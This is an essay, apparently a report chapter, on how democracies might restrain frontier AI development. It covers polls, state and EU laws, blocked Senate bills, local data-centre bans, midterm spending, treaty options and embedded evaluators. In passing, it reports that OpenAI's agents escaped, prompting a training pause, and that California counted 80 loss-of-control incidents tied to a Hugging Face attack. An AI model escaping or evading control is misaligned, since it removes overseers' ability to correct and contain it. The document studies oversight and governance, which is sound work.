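Someone can want rules for AI without wanting to slow its development, or want to slow it without wanting a ban. Pollsters have found majorities for something like all three positions, but they worded their questions very differently.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. The question was about how people felt, and someone who is worried about AI may not want a law restricting it.

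That spring, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so its partner had no obvious reason to hope for that result. But people who accept slower development for the sake of safety aren't necessarily asking for a slowdown, and the question didn't say how much slower development would be.

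Support for a ban is lower. In 2023, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, which researches attitudes to AI, found that 63% of Americans would ban AI smarter than humans. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, polled 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or should at least wait until it is proven safe. The 64% combines both answers, and someone who wants to wait for proof might be happy to see superintelligence in five years.

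Public opinion is clearest on data centres. About 6 in 10 Americans support limiting how many new ones companies can build (Associated Press, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate*, 2026). In a university poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building them (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026).

How much people care is harder to establish. In an NBC News poll in October 2026, only 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Yet in NBC's exit poll for the midterm elections on 3 November, 23% said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Both results can be right because, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out, a voter who picks the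 cost of living as the top issue may still think data centres are crucial if she blames them for her electricity bill. The 56% who called data centres crucial or a major factor were therefore not all voting about AI.

### Laws about disclosure and care

California passed the first American law aimed at frontier developers in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies may still train any model they like, but they must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

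California's legislature had passed a stronger bill a year earlier. It would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying from the industry. New York legislators also passed a ban on releasing models that posed such a risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after they agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

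Illinois also has an AI law, which Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* calls relatively strong. The article reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic support the law, so presumably neither expects it to stop them from building their next models.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest of the laws in force. It forbids some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

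But the Act mostly exempts research and development before a product goes on sale. The threshold for its heavier duties is also ten times the level at which the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training. So a training run banned under that agreement might not count as a systemic risk in Europe.

### Who may overrule the states?

Much of the fight in Washington has been about stopping state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. A last-minute compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

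By June 2026 the effort had lost momentum, according to Semafor. OpenAI had begun asking Congress to build on the state laws instead of overriding them. That month two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft that would partly build on the state laws and partly override them. Top developers would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In return, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

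Trahan also complained that, without a statute, the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access" to new models. The administration had started using export controls to restrict that access, so officials were already restricting AI without a vote in Congress or a published standard.

### The bills that would limit development

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) compares the federal bills that were pending in September. Among those with a realistic chance of passing, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, comes closest to a limit on development. Alongside audits and incident reports, it would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's development work if the company's conduct posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the company refused to comply,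 the government could seek civil or criminal penalties.

This would let a developer that kept good records and had no alarming incidents go as fast as it wanted. But it would also give an official answerable to the president the power to stop a training run in an emergency, which no American official clearly has today.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or that could dominate people. The ban would therefore cover AI that only matched people, which is more than its name suggests. Sanders also wanted to pause AI development until federal safety rules existed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, adopted the proposal in his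 campaign.

None of the safety bills got a vote on its merits before the election. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring a shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", in advanced models. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips debate but fails if any senator objects. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the subject, and Kennedy refused.

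The same thing happened on 29 September, the day Trump signed the White House accord. Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent on his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz blocked it, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Press reports said the Senate blocked the bill, which is accurate but easy to misread, because one senator refused to let it pass without debate and there was no vote to show where the other 99 stood. Bipartisan talks on a different bill had stalled by that morning (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

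Older proposals have done no better. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as referral to a committee on the day it was introduced.

| Measure | Status when last reported | What it requires | Could it stop development? |
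|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law | In force | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| New York's frontier law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties | No |
| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | Tests, safeguards and incident reports for the largest models | No, though the Commission can order a model off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Audits, safety plans and incident reports | Yes, in an emergency |
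| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Blocked by one senator | A way to shut a model down | Only if the company uses it |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Announced in September | No superintelligence | Yes |
| Local data-centre bans | Approved by voters | No large data centres in certain towns | Indirectly, by limiting compute |

### Towns that refused data centres

On 3 November, voters in Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The ban passed with 80% of the vote, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Ohio had 21 such questions on its local ballots. Trapnell counts 41 in ten states and says the restrictive side lost only one of them. Reason counts two losses, and the Ohio Capital Journal found 47 measures. In all three counts, the restrictive side won the great majority.

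Voters in Piqua, also in Ohio, banned data centres and recalled the mayor and two other city commissioners, all of whom had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* describes the recall. A recall is about as direct a sanction as democracy offers, but this one did not reach the Meta executives who had asked for the approval.

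How much do these votes restrict AI? A data centre that stayed just under a 25-megawatt limit could hold about 25,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. On the same assumptions as before, those would perform

25,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

and reach the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI's researchers would ban training in about 11 hours. Reaching 10²⁷, the loosest of the proposed bans, would take about 15 months. The limit therefore keeps out the giant sites that companies want for their next frontier models, but a dangerous model could still come out of a building that complies with it. It also keeps out a large data centre that would only have served ordinary customers.

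Most opponents of data centres weren't trying to stop superintelligence. In August 2026 researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers, the researchers write in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. However, voters who think AI will do more harm than good oppose a local data centre, while those who think it will help society are more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

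Projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, WVXU reports. But the industry's Midwest lobbyist said there were now "a lot of questions about Ohio's attractiveness" (WOWO, *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*). Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before the vote (Rogelberg 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). If enough places follow, training will become slower and more expensive, at least in the United States.

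### What did AI do to the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress. Running on platforms that included a hard line on data centres, they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him.

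The evidence that AI decided the election is mixed. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences, but it is an association between opinions and intentions in one fairly small sample. Someone who has turned against Trump for other reasons may also come to oppose data centres because he praises them.

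Climate Power, a climate policy campaign group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on climate policy among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Voters can trust one party more on an issue without choosing their candidate because of it.

But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the advertisements no longer set anyone apart. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had announced that the state would stop issuing permits, and he still lost. Alternatively, candidates in harder races may have been more willing to try the issue. Neither explanation can be tested without knowing how those candidates would have done with other advertisements.

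A reasonable guess is that data centres added to anger about prices that would have hurt Republicans anyway. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher among voters' concerns. The elections barely tested whether voters wanted to slow frontier development, since most never had a candidate who proposed it.

### What the political money bought

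Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people in the technology industry, together spent more than $110 million. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

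| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Bores primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but Leading the Future's rate means little because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners may not help it. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

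Alex Bores's race is more informative. He had written New York's frontier AI law, and he lost a Democratic primary for the House in June even though his side spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. That counts against the idea that money alone beat him. But whatever caused his loss, it may have served the industry as a warning to other legislators.

It also partly backfired. Safety advocates mobilised, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Both networks then mostly stayed out of close general elections, which received only 5% of their direct spending, according to an Intercept analysis described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future's allies did spend heavily on a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost a seat that her party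 expected to hold.

Elon Musk was the biggest donor, ahead of either network, and spent more than $445 million on the election as a whole. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of that went to Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race.

Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Congress will therefore have members who know how to draft AI legislation. But they owe part of their success to Anthropic, a frontier developer that critics suspect of wanting rules that hurt its rivals.

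### Does policy follow majorities?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whose wishes the federal government follows. They gathered 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten Americans. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups and industries took a side.

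The support of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added affluent people and interest groups to the same model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for affluent people and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Middle-income people often got what they wanted, but mostly when richer people wanted it too. Policy changes favoured by only one in five affluent people were adopted about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% for those favoured by four in five.

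The study has drawn several criticisms:

- The two income groups usually agree, which makes their influence hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both were on the same side in about 90% of the cases. In the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, which hardly looks like an oligarchy.
- Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the model would tend to understate the influence of average citizens even if they had some. It also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.
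- Someone at the 90th percentile earned roughly $146,000 in 2012 dollars. This is a dentist, perhaps, and not Marc Andreessen, so the study can't measure the power of the very rich.

Gilens and Page's finding that American government resists change has held up better than their finding about class. Even when 80% of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. Four in five Americans chose safety rules in Gallup's survey, so on that record the rules would have a slightly less than even chance of being adopted.

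Their measure of interest groups suggests why Public First might matter despite its losses. It compares the groups in favour with the groups against:

ln(F + 1) − ln(A + 1),

where F and A are the numbers strongly in favour and strongly against, and a group with a mild preference counts as half. If eight groups oppose an AI law and nobody powerful supports it, the score is ln 1 − ln 9, or about −2.2. If eight others support it just as strongly, the score rises to zero. AI regulation had few rich friends until recently. It now has some, though a law that passes because Anthropic's money offset Andreessen's is not quite a triumph of popular control.

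### How would democratic action compare with a bargain?

The White House accord took one meeting of about two hours, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it had no special rules for models like ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet, and negotiators had to add them halfway through. But the accord was quick partly because it limited nothing, so its speed is no guide to how long a bargain with real limits would take to negotiate.

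Legislatures can act quickly when they are frightened. In 2008 Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system within two weeks of the Treasury's request. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) cites that response and the one to COVID-19 as signs that Washington can still act. But both mostly involved handing out money, which is easier than telling a rich industry to stop. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment", and the attack on Hugging Face evidently wasn't one.

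The clearest advantage of a bargain is its geographic reach. Trenton's ban applies only within the city. California's law covers most American frontier developers because they have their headquarters there, and the EU's rules apply to any company that wants European customers. None of these measures covers a Chinese laboratory that sells only in China. A federal statute wouldn't either, which is why House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that rushing to regulate would mean that "we will lose the race to China". Only an agreement between governments would address his objection directly, though a country that had already limited its own developers would have something to offer in the talks.

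Ballot measures are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe because they restrict the part of AI that people can see and hear. Legislatures are better at targeting that risk. California and the EU both set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training, and the FRONTIER Act targets catastrophic risk directly. Parties to a bargain would know the most about the technology, but they would also have the most reason to direct the restrictions at their competitors.

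Laws usually last longer than executive orders or company commitments because they are harder to undo. Trump could revoke Biden's AI order alone, and Anthropic could rewrite its own commitment to pause, but neither can repeal a statute. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes how voters in one part of Kansas went further, passing a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, which only another public vote can lift. The ban is durable, but the town might have to hold an election to allow a new data centre that needs hardly any water.

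### Are democracies too slow and too divided?

People who favour a deal among a few can cite almost everything Congress did in 2026 in support. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the House left Washington in mid-September and cancelled nearly two weeks of votes so that members could campaign. Congress couldn't even pass a modest bill on electricity costs, which asked state regulators to consider charging data centres for the grid upgrades they need. The bill passed the House by 417 votes to 3 but won 57 votes in the Senate, where it needed 60. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, Democrats called the bill worthless because it was optional, and passing it would have helped Husted in Ohio.

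If AI is improving as fast as Amodei says, the slowness of Congress and the courts is alarming. The next Congress might pass a law in 2027 and the courts might hear challenges to it in 2028, but by then the models it was written for would be obsolete.

Yet the public was not very divided in 2026. Most Republicans and most Democrats opposed a data centre in their area. The obstacles were rules that let a minority, or one senator, stop a bill. Those rules won't change soon. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Until January 2029, it would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

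That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a law, but it doesn't make a bargain more likely. The president who could veto a limit on frontier AI would also have to negotiate any limit agreed with China. Only a deal among companies could bypass him, and that kind of deal is the most exposed to antitrust suits. Slow institutions are a reason to pursue a bargain only if some small group is willing to restrict AI when Congress isn't, and no such group emerged in 2026.

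### Do elites make deals only under pressure?

The opposite argument is that public pressure makes powerful people restrain themselves, as protests against fallout helped to do before the test ban. On this view, democratic politics produces a bargain when it works, and people who want one should organise voters instead of waiting for executives.

The timing of events in 2026 fits this account. Trump invited the executives to the White House five weeks before an election, while voters were pressing lawmakers to curb AI, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* in The New Indian Express. Abbott stopped granting permits in Texas after calling the state the future epicentre of AI. After Ohio voted, an industry group pledged to be more open with communities and to avoid straining their power and water supplies.

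But pressure achieved very little each time. The accord and the industry's pledge are both voluntary, and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits after Abbott's announcement. Leaders who want to calm the public have every reason to choose the weakest promise that will do it. The people closest to the technology may also have been moved more by fear of accidents than by fear of voters, since OpenAI paused some of its training in August after its agents escaped.

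Binding restrictions came where citizens could write the rule themselves. Ohio's campaigners now want a constitutional amendment banning large data centres across the state, and hope to put it to voters in 2027. Kasler (2026) reports in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that they now need more signatures, because the requirement depends on how many people voted for governor and turnout in November was a record. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans can't vote directly on a nationwide cap. But California lets its citizens propose laws, and most of the companies are there.

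## Can a bargain be made answerable to the public?

Californians could vote on limits for AI companies in their state, but not on a deal between Trump and Xi. Any accountability for a deal like that has to come from conditions attached to it, such as a vote in Congress, an expiry date or published reports. Most of these make a deal slower to reach or harder to keep secret.

### Treaty, statute or executive agreement

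A US president who negotiated a limit on frontier AI could submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Approval takes a two-thirds vote, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and have about 7% of the population, so a defeat wouldn't show that the public opposed the deal.

The president could instead ask both chambers of Congress to approve the bargain by statute, which is how Congress approved an interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles in 1972. A statute gives the House a vote and can include penalties for companies that exceed the limit. Or the president could sign an executive agreement on his own authority, but he would then have to enforce it with powers Congress has already given him, such as export controls.

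| | Who authorises it | What the public sees | Whom voters can punish | Who can end it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The text, hearings and usually a recorded vote | The president's party and senators | In practice, the president alone | Months or years |
| Statute | Both chambers and the president | The same | The president's party and all members of Congress | Congress, by passing another law | Days in a panic, otherwise months or years |
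| Executive agreement | The president | The text, unless it is secret, when only some members of Congress see it | The president's party | This president or any later one | Days |

Senate approval of a treaty doesn't stop a president from withdrawing from it. The Senate voted 93 to 5 for the 1987 treaty that banned the SS-20 missile, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without asking the Senate. A 2023 law forbids presidents to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach a similar rule to an AI treaty, though no court has ruled on whether the NATO law is constitutional.

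### Bargaining at home and abroad

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain both with each other and with the people at home whose approval the deal needs. Putnam called the deals that would win approval at home a "win-set". The two sides can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

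Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how long to pause frontier training. China has less compute and wants a long pause, so it would accept anything from 12 to 30 months. The American president would accept 6 to 24. Both leaders would therefore accept any length from 12 to 24 months, and if they chose the midpoint they would settle on 18.

Now suppose two-thirds of the Senate would approve no more than 15 months. The range shrinks to 12 to 15 months, and the president can truthfully say that 18 would fail. Splitting the difference now gives 13.5 months, which suits the United States better. But if the Senate would approve no more than 9 months, no deal is possible, even though both leaders want one.

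In talks on a nuclear test ban, Kennedy kept asking for more inspections than the Soviet Union would allow, partly because he doubted the Senate would accept fewer. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after the United States had signed it. Putnam called this kind of failure "involuntary defection" because the leader who signed meant to comply.

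A foreign deal can also help get a policy adopted at home. Putnam's main example was the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Each policy already had supporters at home who couldn't get it adopted without foreign pressure. Mike Johnson objects to limits on American companies on the grounds that China would win the AI race. Congress might therefore pass a cap that also bound China, even though it would never pass one that bound only American companies.

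Ratification probably makes deals last longer. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared thousands of American agreements and found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Presidents may send the Senate the deals they already expect to last, which would explain part of the difference. But a treaty needs 67 votes in a full Senate, and neither party has that many seats today, so a ratified treaty starts with supporters in both parties. China would have reason to ask for a Senate vote, because Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Obama never submitted as a treaty.

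Senate approval need not take long. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban seven weeks after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it. Senators can also hear secret evidence in closed session, which protects inspection methods but leaves the public relying on senators to ask good questions.

### Expiry dates and exit conditions

An expiry date gives the public a second chance to refuse a bargain. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers, several of which would lapse after four years unless renewed. Congress kept renewing them with few changes until the public learned how one of them was being used. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

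But a deal that may soon end is less worth keeping. In the repeated game described earlier, each side gets 6 if both hold back, 10 if it cheats alone and 2 if both race. Suppose the deal comes up for renewal next quarter. If it fails, both sides race, and if it passes, it has no further expiry date. When inspectors need k quarters to find a cheat, complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of renewal, r, satisfies

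r ≥ (1 − δ) / [δ(2δᵏ⁻¹ − 1)].

With a δ of 0.9, the chance of renewal has to be at least 11% if inspectors find cheating within one quarter, and at least 61% if they need six. Short terms are therefore much safer when inspectors find cheating quickly, assuming a brief head start isn't decisive.

The renewal rule must also account for the Senate, where 41 members can block most bills. If the limit lapsed whenever Congress failed to act, a minority could end it without voting against it. Congress could guarantee itself a vote by a fixed date and let a simple majority decide, as it has done for trade agreements. Six months' notice before any lapse would give inspectors time to check that nobody had exceeded the limit early.

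A halt that might last decades also needs published conditions for lifting it. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a public decision could bind an authority for two years, or until a specified event, such as a model passing a benchmark. Anthropic's experience with its scaling policy suggests such conditions are hard to write, because its models passed tests that turned out not to settle the question.

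Some conditions may be impossible to measure at present. Amodei's essay describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the third level, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, would need "a speedometer nobody has built". It would be safer if meeting a condition triggered a public report and a vote rather than automatically lifting a restriction.

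### What could the public see?

Total research transparency, as in Plan A, would increase visibility the most. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a member of METR's staff explains how little outsiders can learn without it. METR sent AI companies a questionnaire about the risk of losing control of their models. Every question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

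She concedes that publishing everything would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

Public incident reports would be far less burdensome. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Citizens shouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to learn a figure like that. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar delay would suit AI incidents.

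### Evaluators inside the companies

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

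This is much more than outsiders had in July, and OpenAI offered it voluntarily, but it falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and in many cases it approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though checking this was the main reason for embedding evaluators.

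Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish as late as 5 October, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

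Even an evaluator that can publish freely may hold back. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they told Reuters that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. A company that can refuse access next time has some power over the current report, and a law that guaranteed access would remove most of that power.

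Employees need protection too. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access, and independent control of findings.

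Better access wouldn't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether a result means much outside the test setting.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes in full a post in which David Sacks charges that METR is too close to Anthropic but gives no evidence. The American Conservative linked both organisations to a funder, Open Philanthropy. METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy among its funders, but its list ends with "many others", so the claim may or may not be right.

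The list does support Sacks in another way, because it includes donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Townhall connects with the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. But Tallinn is one of many supporters, and this link doesn't show that he has influenced any report.

METR now turns down money from frontier developers and donations from their employees. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, within limits, and acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR still depends on the companies for free access to their models, which it needs for its research.

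Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company "expects to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. This is a forecast of both companies' spending, not a fee, so the claim that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion is wrong, or at least unsupported. Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, but neither company's announcement gives the amount.

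Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be the bigger conflict of interest. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that the two companies have had a partnership since 2025 to bring Claude into the work of Accenture's clients. An investment of $200 million a year is under 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so it could probably afford to lose the evaluation work. But a damning report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture recommends to its clients.

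*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares conflicts like this with Arthur Andersen's. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. The paper also describes a case where industry money worked. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers. The association also insured the boilers, so it presumably had a reason to find the faulty ones.

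Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as inspectors are in older industries. The money needn't come from the company under inspection. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect the auditors, funded mainly by fees on listed companies. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run.

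### Citizens chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the body that sets up an assembly also sets its "remit", the question the members must answer. An AI company could therefore ask an assembly how its models should talk about politics without asking whether to build the next model.

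The most important part of a citizens' assembly is what happens to its recommendations. Ireland had 99 citizens spend five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017. They recommended liberalising it, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed in a referendum. In 2019 France chose 150 people to propose climate policies. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members gave his government's response an average mark of about 3 out of 10.

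A citizens' assembly improves authorisation only if a legislature must respond to its recommendations or they must be put to a referendum. The process also takes time. In Ireland, about 18 months passed between the assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum. A law could start an assembly automatically when an emergency halt began, so that its report was ready before the first renewal vote. Ovadya and colleagues put arrangements of this kind at level 4 on their scale, provided the result is binding.

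### A one-month pause and a convention

Forethought has sketched a plan to decide in advance when the public debate should happen. The United States would commit to pausing frontier development for one month once AI reached a threshold marking the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI makes technology advance far faster. During that month, a convention would draft treaties on the issues about to arise, including limits on AI, new weapons, ownership of resources in space, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

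The trigger would use technical benchmarks and figures on investment and the wider economy, with a panel of leading experts making the final decision. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal models. The delegates would give their views, but the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". Forethought compares this to the founding of the United Nations, and says the United States wrote almost all of the UN charter.

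The plan's main strength is that the pause is short. If a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States could pause for one month and keep most of its lead. A fixed event would also give legislatures and campaigners something to prepare for.

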